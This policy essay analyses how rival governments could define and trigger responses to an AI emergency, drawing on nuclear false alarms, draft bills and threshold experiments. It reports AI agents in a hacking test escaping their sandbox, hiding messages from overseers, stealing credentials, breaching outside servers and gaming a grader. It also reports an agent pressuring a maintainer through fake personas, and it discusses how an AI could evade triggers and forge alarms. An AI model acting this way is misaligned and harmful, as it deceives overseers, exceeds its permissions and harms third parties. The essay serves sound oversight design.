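The American warning system uses satellites to detect the heat of a missile's engine, and radars to track the missile itself later. The Nautilus Institute says American commanders still use both signs when they judge a threat. A reflection that fools a heat sensor is unlikely to fool a radar as well. But comparing the two takes time. An intercontinental missile arrives in about 30 minutes, and radar picks it up several minutes after launch. Missiles from submarines leave even less time. For AI, different kinds of evidence could include model tests, cloud traffic and reports from the victims of an intrusion, but these would seldom all be available on the first day.

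Exercises need to be easy to tell from real emergencies. After the false alarms, NORAD built a separate site for testing software and changed its line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack. The repairs and management changes cost more than $16 million, according to GAO testimony in 1985. However, an exercise that avoids the live system cannot show whether that system works.

If every party holds the raw data, no single agency can select only the part that suits it. Other analysts could have found that the North Vietnamese were unsure where the American ships were if they had seen all the Tonkin intercepts. The parties to an AI agreement would need copies of the data that they could trust, made before any dispute. But wider access exposes companies' secrets and shows an adversary the gaps in the monitoring.

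The parties could also count a silent sensor as an alarm. If each of three sensors goes down by accident in 1% of months, the two-of-three rule would then misfire in about 0.12% of months, or roughly once in 70 years. A government would gain nothing by disconnecting a sensor to hide something. But a saboteur could cause a false alarm more easily, since breaking a sensor is simpler than forging its data.

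Human confirmation is the most popular safeguard and probably the most overrated. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the alarm of 3 June 1980 in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). NORAD judged the data false at 2:40 a.m. Nine minutes later an officer at the Pentagon raised the alert level, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Hart and Goldwater say the officer did it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that too generous. He thinks the officers followed their checklists over their own judgement, partly because the procedures were based on the assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute, and no checklist let them record that they did not trust the screen.

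People add protection when they can check evidence the machine has not already processed. Suppose an official with independent evidence rejects 19 in 20 false alarms, but also one in ten real ones. With a single sensor, the share of alarms that are genuine rises from 8% to 60%, while detection falls from 99% to 89%. An official who only reads the same screen adds delay but no protection. Podvig points out that this problem would be worse if an AI system had produced the assessment and nobody could explain how.

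Because early alarms will often be wrong, a graded response starts with a small step. From January 1979 to June 1980, American duty officers held about 3,850 conferences at the lowest level. Four alarms went to the second level, which brought in senior commanders, and none reached the third, which would have included the president. In March 1980 a Soviet training launch seemed to threaten an area that included part of Oregon. Commanders called a second-level conference and ended it five minutes later, after the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, according to a White House memo published by the National Security Archive.

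An AI agreement could work similarly. One alarm would oblige a developer to preserve its logs, cut the suspect system's outside connections and start no new training for two days. A longer halt would require a second alarm from a different kind of source. With the three sensors described above, a two-day hold would happen by mistake about once in three years and a longer halt about once in 280 years. If a longer halt costs a hundred times as much as a hold, false alarms would cost about a fiftieth as much under this arrangement as they would if every alarm triggered the longer halt.

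The first step has to be easy to reverse in practice. Restoring a hospital's diagnostic service after two days would not undo the delays to patients' care, so some uses would need backups or exemptions. Rivals may also misread a precaution. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

An adversary could also trigger one hold after another until the developer stopped complying. If a sensor keeps raising false alarms, it would be better to stop it from starting holds by itself than to suspend it. The sensor could then still confirm an alarm from another source, whereas a suspension rule would let a forger disable a good sensor by making it look unreliable.

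## Defining an AI emergency so that rivals cannot plausibly dispute it

A graded response limits the harm from false alarms, but the parties still have to agree on what triggers each step. Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory games about climate thresholds, published in 2012, suggest how much damage a vague definition can do.

Ten players each held 20 chips, ten that cost €0.10 to give away and ten that cost €1. Every chip given returned €0.05 to each player. If the group gave fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Most groups reached 150. When players knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, they gave far fewer chips and missed it almost every time. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

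If the threshold is known to be 150 chips and a group is giving exactly that many, a player who keeps back a €1 chip saves €0.95 but brings on the €15 loss. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, keeping one back raises the chance of that loss by only one percentage point, an expected loss of €0.15, so the player does better by keeping it. The expensive chips are worth giving only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. In 2014 Barrett and Dannenberg tried ranges of different widths, and behaviour changed abruptly at a dividing line of this kind. Making a vague threshold somewhat less vague may therefore achieve very little.

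The comparison with AI is imperfect because the experimenters had fixed a real threshold and could reveal it. A treaty can set the point at which governments must act, but it cannot establish where AI becomes dangerous, and a government that thinks the danger lies elsewhere may still hold back.

### What exact conditions cost

The World Bank's pandemic bonds had a very precise trigger. In 2017 the bank sold $320 million of them to investors, who earned high interest but agreed that some or all of their money would go to poor countries if an outbreak met the contract's conditions. A coronavirus outbreak had to be at least 12 weeks old, have killed a minimum number of people, including at least 20 in a second country, and still be growing in the poorest countries.

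The World Health Organization learned of the new pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The World Bank's pandemic bonds required a 12-week wait, so they could not pay before 24 March 2020, when more than 15,000 people had died. The condition on the outbreak's growth took longer to meet because it depended on case counts from countries that could do few tests. The bank announced in mid-April that the outbreak had met every condition, and $196 million went to 64 countries, about $3 million each. An Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,000 people in Congo from 2018 never qualified, because only a few people died abroad.

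The investors had little to dispute, since the conditions were mostly counts and the bank already held their money. But a government trying to stop an outbreak needs the money in the first weeks. An AI agreement that waited for a count of victims would also trigger a response too late.

### Counting operations

Most proposed AI treaties start from the computing power used to train a model, which outsiders can estimate before anyone is hurt. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found thresholds of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used 10²⁶, a hundred thousand times the lowest figure. Researchers also disagree about whether to count computing done after the main training run. Better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result, so any threshold goes out of date, and some researchers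 would revise it every couple of months.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require audits of models, security and management above a compute threshold, measured in operations. Crossing the threshold would not itself stop development, but a network of national AI safety institutes could then pause it if the network judged the risks unacceptable.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a stricter draft in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and further training of an existing model with more than 10²³. Permitted runs above 10²² would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Owners of more than 16 advanced chips would have to move them to monitored buildings.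 At the speed assumed earlier for such chips, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations but five years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could not quickly reach the banned level.

A run does not start unless both inspectors approve it, so an adversary who wants it to start has to persuade both. Once the run has started, the advantage shifts to the country hosting it. The treaty's technical body can pause a run that alarms it, but the United States and China can each veto the body's decisions, so the host could lift the pause. In an emergency, the body's head could also change a threshold for up to 30 days without the two governments' agreement.

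The FRONTIER Act, in the version before the U.S. House of Representatives, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later training. It lets officials raise that number but not lower it, which makes sense if the main worry is burdening harmless companies, but less so if efficient methods soon make it possible to train a dangerous model with fewer operations.

### Testing what a model can do

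A capability threshold relates more directly to the danger than an electricity threshold does, because it concerns what a model can do. The FRONTIER Act calls for large developers to publish the "risk thresholds" they use to judge whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk". Each developer chooses its own thresholds, subject to minimum requirements that a regulator would write later.

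Testing is not yet reliable enough to settle a dispute between rivals. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a question can change a model's score considerably, and that Britain's safety institute says its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite Luca Righetti's point that a model that can't answer hard biology questions is probably no help in making a biological weapon, but one that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous. Righetti would work backwards from evidence that would persuade almost anybody, such as a controlled trial of whether untrained people get further with the model than without it. Such a trial takes months, though, and models that recognise tests could make the cheaper alternatives unreliable.

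Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose proposals the review also covers, would instead make developers show that a model is safe. This matters a great deal when an adversary works by creating doubt, because unclear evidence would delay the model instead of preventing a regulator from acting. Developers would object, correctly for now, that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe, so a strict version of the rule amounts to a ban.

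### Defining the incident

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only cases where the model does this by helping with a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. An emergency order requires the risk to be "present or impending".

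The numbers look exact, but they apply to a forecast of an attack's victims, so two officials could honestly disagree about whether a model might injure 40 people or 60.

A second definition in the bill sets off reports instead of orders. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), changes them or copies them out.
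- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
- The developer loses control of the model.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A developer must report within 72 hours of learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one of these has happened, and must tell the police within 24 hours if somebody could soon die or be seriously injured. The bill does not define loss of control.

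The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This definition sets no minimum harm, so a customer-service program that invents refunds might meet it. The act also covers sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. It excludes any of these events that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means provoking a system on purpose to find its flaws. Without the exclusion, companies would have to report every bad result in the laboratory, which would discourage them from looking for bad results.

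### Asking named experts

Experts can judge events that nobody thought to define, but they may disagree. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers must decide that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk and fails to achieve "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation before they refer it to the secretary of commerce. The bill counts mitigation as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would have to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a disaster, and two competent verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions.

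Each developer also hires its own verifier. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the industry, and it gives them an incentive to report problems. A verifier can lose its licence if it approves a developer whose models turn out to be badly protected, unless it had reported the problem. But the 72-hour deadline for a referral starts only when the verifier reaches a decision, and nothing limits how long that takes.

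| Trigger | Clarity | Timing | Closeness to the danger | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | High, once the parties agree what to count | Before training | Low | More efficient methods, or several smaller runs |
| Measured capability | Moderate | Before release, if testing comes first | Fairly high | Weak tests, or a model that recognises tests |
| Defined incident | High for deaths, low for loss of control | Usually after something has gone wrong | High | Not investigating, or calling the event a test |
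| Finding by named experts | Low | Whenever the experts have access | High | Choosing friendly experts, or limiting what they see |

Governments without an agreed definition of an AI emergency use whatever law they have. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models under export-control law. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the episode as a shutdown, although the order had not required Anthropic to shut anything down.

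### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best available test of these definitions, because OpenAI has published a dated account of it. It began with tasks that OpenAI's agents could not complete. On 8 May, during training, one agent needed files from the internet but had no access. It tried and failed to get out through an internal server that supplied software packages, and left a file there. Four days later another agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the notes and answered them, and the server became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned, according to OpenAI's technical report. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the server, and an internal team noticed some of this activity.

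On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the server. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test that asks agents to break into software and retrieve a hidden code. The responders also saw that the agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the server failed under the load of the agents' activity. OpenAI then discovered how far the agents had got, took the server offline, closed the flaws it knew about, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the problem did not yet know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

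Within a day the agents had found another way onto the internet and rebuilt the board by hiding messages in folder names. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. On 10 July one found 14 users' access credentials in a public dataset and shared them. Another wrote in its reasoning that attacking the company was "arguably unauthorized", but that it still needed the solution. From 11 to 13 July agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of these agents already had the correct answers, but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found them.

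Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. It said an AI agent system had driven the attack "end to end", according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). It did not know which model the system used, or whether that model was hosted by a company or available for anyone to download, SecurityBrief UK reports. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

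By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's own network. On 19 July they took control of a research cluster, and an alert about their activity led OpenAI to begin shutting down the test. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on a third company's service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July in a post that it has since updated (OpenAI (2026)). It reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

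### Which definitions would have fired

A compute trigger would have fired first. OpenAI describes the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and by MIRI's account GPT-4 had already passed 10²⁵ operations in 2023, so MIRI's draft would almost certainly have forbidden the training. The proposal by Scholefield and colleagues would probably have required an audit. Both rules would have applied regardless of what the agents did, and would also have caught many models that never attacked anyone.

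A capability trigger would have worked poorly, because the agents broke out during the test meant to measure their capability. Their scores also overstated how well they could solve the tasks, since many had cheated, and did not measure their ability to escape. OpenAI said on 28 July that it would take the matter to its internal safety bodies once its review was complete.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the most likely ground for a report is loss of control. OpenAI could have argued that it never lost control, because it stopped the agents once it tried. A regulator could have replied that the agents ran unchecked for eleven days, from 8 to 19 July, because nobody at OpenAI knew they needed to be stopped.

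The report's deadline would have depended on when OpenAI had enough facts for a reasonable belief. If it had them on 27 June, the report was due on 30 June, eleven days before agents first broke into Hugging Face's servers. If it had them on 5 July, the report was due on 8 July, three days before the break-in. If it had them only on 20 July, the report was due two days after OpenAI's public announcement. This gives a company that wants to avoid reporting a reason not to put the facts together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others, but nothing in the published record shows that it did so on purpose.

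An emergency order would have been harder to justify than a report. The secretary of commerce could have argued that agents able to break into a major company without direction might soon do a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI could have answered that the agents were only trying to get test answers. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped investigate, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A claim of imminent catastrophe looks weak when the victim's own staff say this, even though an agent that was trying to break things could use the same skills.

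The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied. Tom's Hardware points out that the agents were in a structured test, which the bill excludes. Rep. Lieu's office (2026) nevertheless presents such break-ins as a reason to pass it. The government could have argued that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", and that a test stops being controlled when it reaches somebody else's servers. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill leaves undefined. The bill also targets companies that offer a covered system to outside customers, so OpenAI might have denied that the bill covered a research model never meant for release. GPT-5.6 Sol played only a smaller part in the incident.

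Nobody had licensed any verifiers in July 2026. The closest equivalent was a review by METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI connected the two investigations. OpenAI asked for the review and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the 27 June decision to let the test continue. The review may be entirely sound, but a rival government would first have questioned OpenAI's choice of dates.

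| Definition | When it would have fired | On whose evidence | What the company or a rival could dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's ban at 10²⁴ operations | Before training | The developer's estimate, checked by inspectors | Whether the number marks any real danger |
| Developer's own capability threshold | After the company had reviewed the test | OpenAI | What scores obtained by cheating mean |
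| FRONTIER Act incident report | By 30 June, 8 July or 23 July | OpenAI's security staff | What loss of control means, and when OpenAI knew |
| AI Kill Switch Act incident report | By 4 August, if at all | OpenAI | Whether the agents were still in a test |
| FRONTIER Act verifier's referral | Up to 72 hours after the verifier's decision | Records the verifier had asked for | Whether a catastrophe was imminent |

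All the reports depend on OpenAI's evidence, but it took records from both companies to prove the link between the two investigations. Credentials that OpenAI found in its agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had seen stolen, and a third party with both sets of records could have checked the match. From 16 to 20 July, before anyone had compared the records, the public knew that AI agents had attacked a major company but not whose agents they were. In those four days, an adversary could have named a culprit to start a quarrel between Washington and Beijing.

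### Severity levels and response plans

Plans for a loss of control usually sort incidents by severity. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* proposes three classes, based on how much infrastructure people would have to shut down. In Class 0, operators disrupt at most one data centre. In Class 1, authorities shut down cloud regions or parts of the network. In Class 2, they cut off power or production across whole countries. This would cause deaths that only an imminent loss of human control could justify.

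The paper also recommends different responses to accidents and adversaries. For accidents, it recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt a falling stock market, because they are quick to reset. Against a system that is actively resisting, it recommends steps that officials authorise one at a time and keep in place until they have checked that the threat is gone. It recommends using circuit breakers only rarely for Class 2, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

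The Hugging Face incident fits neither type well. The agents deliberately got around controls, as an adversary would, but they did it for a test score. OpenAI's report also describes a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. If the response depended on the type, the company and its critics would each argue for the one they preferred. A trigger should therefore depend on what a system did, and investigators can determine its reasons later.

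The paper uses the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which loss of control means that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". OpenAI regained control within days, so by that definition there was no loss of control in July. There clearly was under the AI Kill Switch Act's definition, if its exclusion for tests is set aside. Since the FRONTIER Act doesn't define loss of control, a company's lawyers could choose the report's stricter definition.

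The paper also mentions two 2025 reports from RAND, an American research institute. One argues that planning for such incidents is urgent and outlines where to begin. The other sets out a framework for emergency preparedness that stresses readiness within organisations and coordination between them. In July, coordination was weak even inside one company, where the team handling the outage was not the one that had noticed the message board in May.

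### A sample trigger

A trigger that tries to avoid these problems could have five parts.

1. **Coverage.** The agreement covers any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, including later training, and any smaller model that matches one of these on agreed tests.
2. **Hold.** The two-day hold suggested earlier (logs kept, outside connections cut, no new training) starts if one of three things happens. An agent that the developer itself is running executes commands on another organisation's computers without permission, or gains administrator rights over the systems meant to contain it, or keeps running for an hour after an authorised person has ordered it to stop. Events during tests count.
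3. **Evidence.** The developer, a victim or a testing institute can start a hold by submitting logs. If the developer does not hand over its own logs within 24 hours, the others treat the event as confirmed.
4. **Halt.** If logs from two organisations match, the developer must stop the model and everything derived from it for 30 days, unless three of five named institutes vote against this within 48 hours. One institute is American, one is Chinese, and both governments have accepted the other three in advance.
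5. **End.** The halt lapses after 30 days unless three of the five vote to extend it.

Given what happened in July, the hold would have started by 5 July, when OpenAI confirmed that agents had taken over the server. The halt could have followed by 18 July if Hugging Face had recognised the address of OpenAI's server when it announced the breach. That would have been a day before the agents took over the research cluster, but a week after the first break-in.

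The hold alone would probably not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI in effect imposed one on itself from 5 to 7 July, and the agents got out the next day through a different flaw. But the hold would have shown outsiders the logs, including the message board, six days before the attack began, and they might have asked the question that OpenAI's leaders did not. Drafters could also require the outside connections to stay off until an institute is satisfied. That would be safer, but companies would try much harder to avoid a hold of unknown length than one of two days.

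The first step is short partly to give companies less reason to hide incidents. Suppose a victim's logs would expose a hidden incident half the time. A developer that expects to lose two days by reporting will report if the penalty for concealment is worth more than four days' work. If reporting led straight to a 30-day halt, the penalty would have to exceed 60 days' work.

There are five institutes because the rivals' own institutes will often vote for their own side. If an American model is at fault, the American institute may well oppose the halt while the Chinese one supports it, leaving the three neutral institutes to decide. If each neutral institute independently has a one-in-five chance of giving way, having three instead of one cuts an adversary's chance of getting a majority from 20% to about 10%. The institutes would also have to stay in office until the parties agree on successors,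 to avoid the fate of the WTO's Appellate Body.

The sample still has serious gaps. It binds developers, so it can do little about a model that anybody can download, and OpenAI expects openly available models to reach comparable abilities soon. The hold also leaves out break-ins by customers' agents, because criminals already use AI for hacking and would otherwise trigger it constantly. A developer could exploit that exclusion by running its riskiest work through a friendly customer. A rival could also stage an incident by stealing a developer's credentials and using its agents to attack someone, and the developer's logs would then match the victim's.

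Espionage is probably the hardest problem. American and Chinese intelligence services routinely break into foreign computers, and neither government would sign a rule that halted its best model whenever a developer helped them do so. Both would demand an exemption, much as the FRONTIER Act leaves lawful federal activity out of its definition of catastrophic risk. A government could then protect a runaway system by describing the system's attack as an intelligence operation, and no other government could check. The rule could exempt only operations whose details a government had filed under seal with the institutes beforehand, but intelligence services are unlikely to agree to that.

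The trigger would also miss a system that never breaks into anything. The model in AI 2027 sabotages safety research inside the company that built it, using only the access its developers gave it, so no victim outside the company would have logs to compare.

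## How far the mechanisms would resist an AI that exploits rivalries

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get test answers, not to set governments against each other. An AI system that tried to keep governments from acting together would be harder to counter. Nobody has observed such a conflict, so any account of it has to be inferred from what human adversaries have done to these mechanisms and what current AI systems have done to people.

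### What AI systems have done to people so far

The best measurements of AI persuasion come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). People in Britain chatted by text with a partner who tried to move them towards a set position on a policy question. They were not told whether the partner was a person or an AI model. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the questions and had about eight hours of paid research. The AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI model raised it by about 21 pence.

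The advantage seems to come from volume. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the experimenters limited the models to a debater's speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. Five to ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

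None of this shows that an AI can persuade a government. The listeners were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test negotiators or politicians. A minister has staff, colleagues and a party to answer to. A few points of extra persuasion would matter mainly in a closely divided group, like the 6–4 committee in AI 2027.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which funded that study, saw a cruder kind of pressure in its own tests. According to its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times, and in ten runs agents acted against real people or organisations online. In the worst case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented people to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer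 refused. When somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Some of its instructions also misled agents into believing they could not solve the task within its limits. AISI is unsure how far the agent understood that the people were real.

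Surrounding the decision-maker with a fake crowd is a good tactic against any rule that gives one person a veto. But the software maintainer could read the code and judge it, whoever vouched for it. A foreign minister who hears that a rival is cheating on a treaty often has no comparable evidence to examine.

### From negotiation to release

An AI system that expects governments to try to halt it one day could block a pact while they are still negotiating, just by convincing one of them that the pact favors its rival. If a government gains 10 from a pact when its rival complies and loses 30 when the rival cheats, it should sign only if it puts the chance of cheating below 25%. Raising one side's estimate from 20% to 26% is enough to prevent an agreement.

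In September 2026 Donald Trump was already saying that AI's critics were playing into the hands of people who might be "political people" or China, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. An official who reports a dangerous system may therefore first have to show that he isn't working for the Democrats or for Beijing. In November Trump told CBS that he didn't "mind guardrails" but did not want rules that put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He also said that China has no guardrails, although Chinese law has regulated public chatbots since 2023. At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, he rejected any global regulation of AI, Interfax-Ukraine reported.

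Evidence that each side can check for itself is probably the best defence at this stage. The two governments plan to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. That would at least let each government repeat some of the other's tests.

Once a pact exists, quiet years endanger it because nobody sees any benefit from it. Mengesha warns that without steady money and staff, warning indicators decay into occasional check-ins that give no early warning, which makes them look even less worth funding. An adversary could weaken the pact without attacking it openly by helping people who have honest reasons for wanting changes, such as a finance ministry looking for savings or a hospital group asking for an exemption. If a pact has a 5% chance each year of losing an essential member, it has about a 40% chance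 of losing one within ten years. If an adversary raises the yearly chance to 10%, the ten-year chance rises to about 65%. Drafters could make every exemption expire unless the parties renew it, so that neglect would strengthen the pact.

An adversary can avoid a trigger by staying just below its threshold. American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so people with money to hide split their cash into smaller deposits. Congress made that a crime in 1986, and banks now add up each customer's transactions over a day. An AI system could evade the sample trigger in the same way, by obeying a stop order after 55 minutes or breaking into computers through a customer's account.

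Counting small breaches together helps, but it creates false alarms. Suppose innocent small breaches happen at random, on average once a quarter. If three breaches in a quarter trigger the response, there will be a false alarm about once every three years, and the adversary can take at most two steps a quarter without triggering it. If the threshold is five, there will be a false alarm about once every 70 years, but the adversary can take up to four steps a quarter.

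When a trigger is invoked, the adversary disputes whether it is valid or whether the accuser has standing to invoke it, as Russia and Iran did with the snapback. An AI can easily write a hundred such objections. It could start by pointing out that the two governments use different names for what their incident channel covers. A government reluctant to send an alert could say that the system was too weak to count as "super intelligence".

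English building law limits this kind of delay well. Since 1998, either side in a construction dispute has been able to ask an adjudicator for a ruling, normally within 28 days. The loser must comply at once and can argue in court later, so stalling gains it little. Governments have no court to force them to comply, but they could agree that a hold stays in place while a named panel hears the objections.

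After a halt begins, the adversary presses for an early release. A system that is actually shut down cannot argue for its release, but its customers, its developer and other AI systems can. Requiring two votes for release, some weeks apart, might help because the effect of persuasion fades. This would help less if people kept hearing the same arguments between the votes, and Hackenburg and colleagues have not tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

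The adversary can also trigger the mechanism falsely, with forged signals or a staged break-in. Suppose an official is 90% sure that a warning system is good, meaning that nine in ten of its alarms are real, and sees a 10% chance that it is bad, meaning that only one in ten is real. After two false alarms in a row, the official should be 90% sure that the system is bad.

A false alarm can also turn rivals against each other. Under the sample trigger, only the accused developer stops, so a 30-day halt in the United States would give Chinese developers 30 days to catch up, and Washington would suspect Beijing of staging the incident. If the other side's strongest comparable model had to stop too, neither government would gain by staging an incident. But an innocent company would then have to halt its model because of another company's failure, which governments would find very hard to accept.

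### Who has to be turned

The table shows how many people or governments an adversary would have to win over, deceive or impersonate under each mechanism's rules. It leaves out the state that hosts a dangerous system, although that state can obstruct a physical shutdown under any of the mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Smallest group that can block it | Smallest group that can set it off wrongly | What remains if the trigger is disputed |
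|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's Article 5 | One ally, for joint action | All 32 allies for joint action, one for its own forces | Help from allies who are convinced |
| Iran snapback | Nine Council members with no permanent member opposed, though one member can obstruct enforcement | One permanent member that belongs to the deal | Sanctions by the states that accept them |
| Hotline | Either government, by not answering | One impostor, or one official with the key | Other channels and a written record |
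| Conduct rules and launch notices | Either government | One crew, or one office that forgets a notice | The daily routine, which needs no trigger |
| Test-ban monitoring network | One host, for its own stations | Nobody, because the network accuses no one | Raw data that every member holds |
| FRONTIER Act order | The secretary of commerce | The secretary, for up to 45 days | The order, until a hearing or court ends it |
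| Base-closure list | The president, by not sending it to Congress | A majority of the commission, with the president | The whole list, unless Congress rejects it |
| Sample AI halt | The developer if nobody else has logs, otherwise three of five institutes | One intruder who plants matching logs, unless three institutes object | The halt, unless three institutes vote against it in time |

A single person or government can block or misuse both the hotline and the FRONTIER Act order. Beijing unilaterally suspended its hotline with the American military in August 2022. The two governments agreed in November 2023 to restore the line but have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The base-closure list is hard to misuse, but a president can easily stop it.

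These differences are a reason to combine mechanisms. The sample trigger does this by letting several parties start a hold and giving five institutes a vote on the halt.

### The case for agreeing in advance

Supporters point out that prior agreement leaves an adversary fewer decisions to corrupt. Suppose five governments face an emergency with no plan. Each must agree to an account of what happened, a response and a time limit, which makes 15 decisions. If an adversary has an independent 5% chance of spoiling each decision, all 15 succeed only 46% of the time. If the governments settled the response and the time limit beforehand, five decisions remain, and the chance of success rises to 77%. If they also agreed to accept a monitoring body's finding about what happened, the adversary can spoil only that finding, and the chance rises to 95%.

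The adversary would concentrate on corrupting the one finding. But the governments would still be better off than with no plan unless the extra effort gave the adversary more than a 54% chance of success.

An early agreement also gives officials time to think. In the persuasion experiments, the AI lost its advantage when it had to write at human speed. Over months of negotiation, officials can check claims, ask their own experts and reconsider. In a crisis, they may have to deal with dozens of claims in an hour.

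Agreeing in advance also makes obstruction easier to see. With a registry like the one Mengesha proposes, others could compare what companies and agencies promised with what they did. When Russia's test-ban monitoring stations went silent in 2019, they attracted attention because everybody knew they should have been sending data. Mengesha also argues that where no institution can enforce promises, a pact should be compared with no coordination at all. By that standard, a pact that sometimes fails can still be well worth having.

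### The case against

Sceptics reply that a capable adversary can learn from a published rule what to avoid, much as Volkswagen's engineers learned from the official emissions test when to turn on the pollution controls. Secrecy could partly solve this, and Mengesha would let the public see the scenarios but restrict who can read the planned responses. However, an AI that is good at hacking might read the restricted files anyway, and rivals cannot be reassured by promises they haven't seen.

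Randomising inspections works better than keeping their schedule secret. If inspectors have a 1-in-20 chance of visiting on any given day, they will visit at least once during a 30-day plot 79% of the time, even if the plotter knows the odds. The visits help only if inspectors would recognise signs of the plot.

A more serious objection is that some governments keep their promises less reliably than others. Brett Ashley Leeds (2003) found that major powers, non-democracies and states whose power or institutions had changed since signing were more likely to break alliances in wartime. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch (2004) argued that democracies may be the less reliable allies, since the voters and leaders who must keep a promise are often not the ones who made it. The evidence doesn't settle which kind of government would keep an AI pact better, but it suggests that an adversary would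 treat them differently.

In Washington, the AI could exploit political divisions. The Democrats won the November midterms, and Trump's own administration is divided over China. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero already recommends a human version of this strategy in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, advising Beijing to "negotiate night and day" with friendly members of Trump's team. Scott Bessent, who proposed the AI alert system, also runs one of the departments that helped draft the latest chip restrictions. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", but he has only two years left in office.

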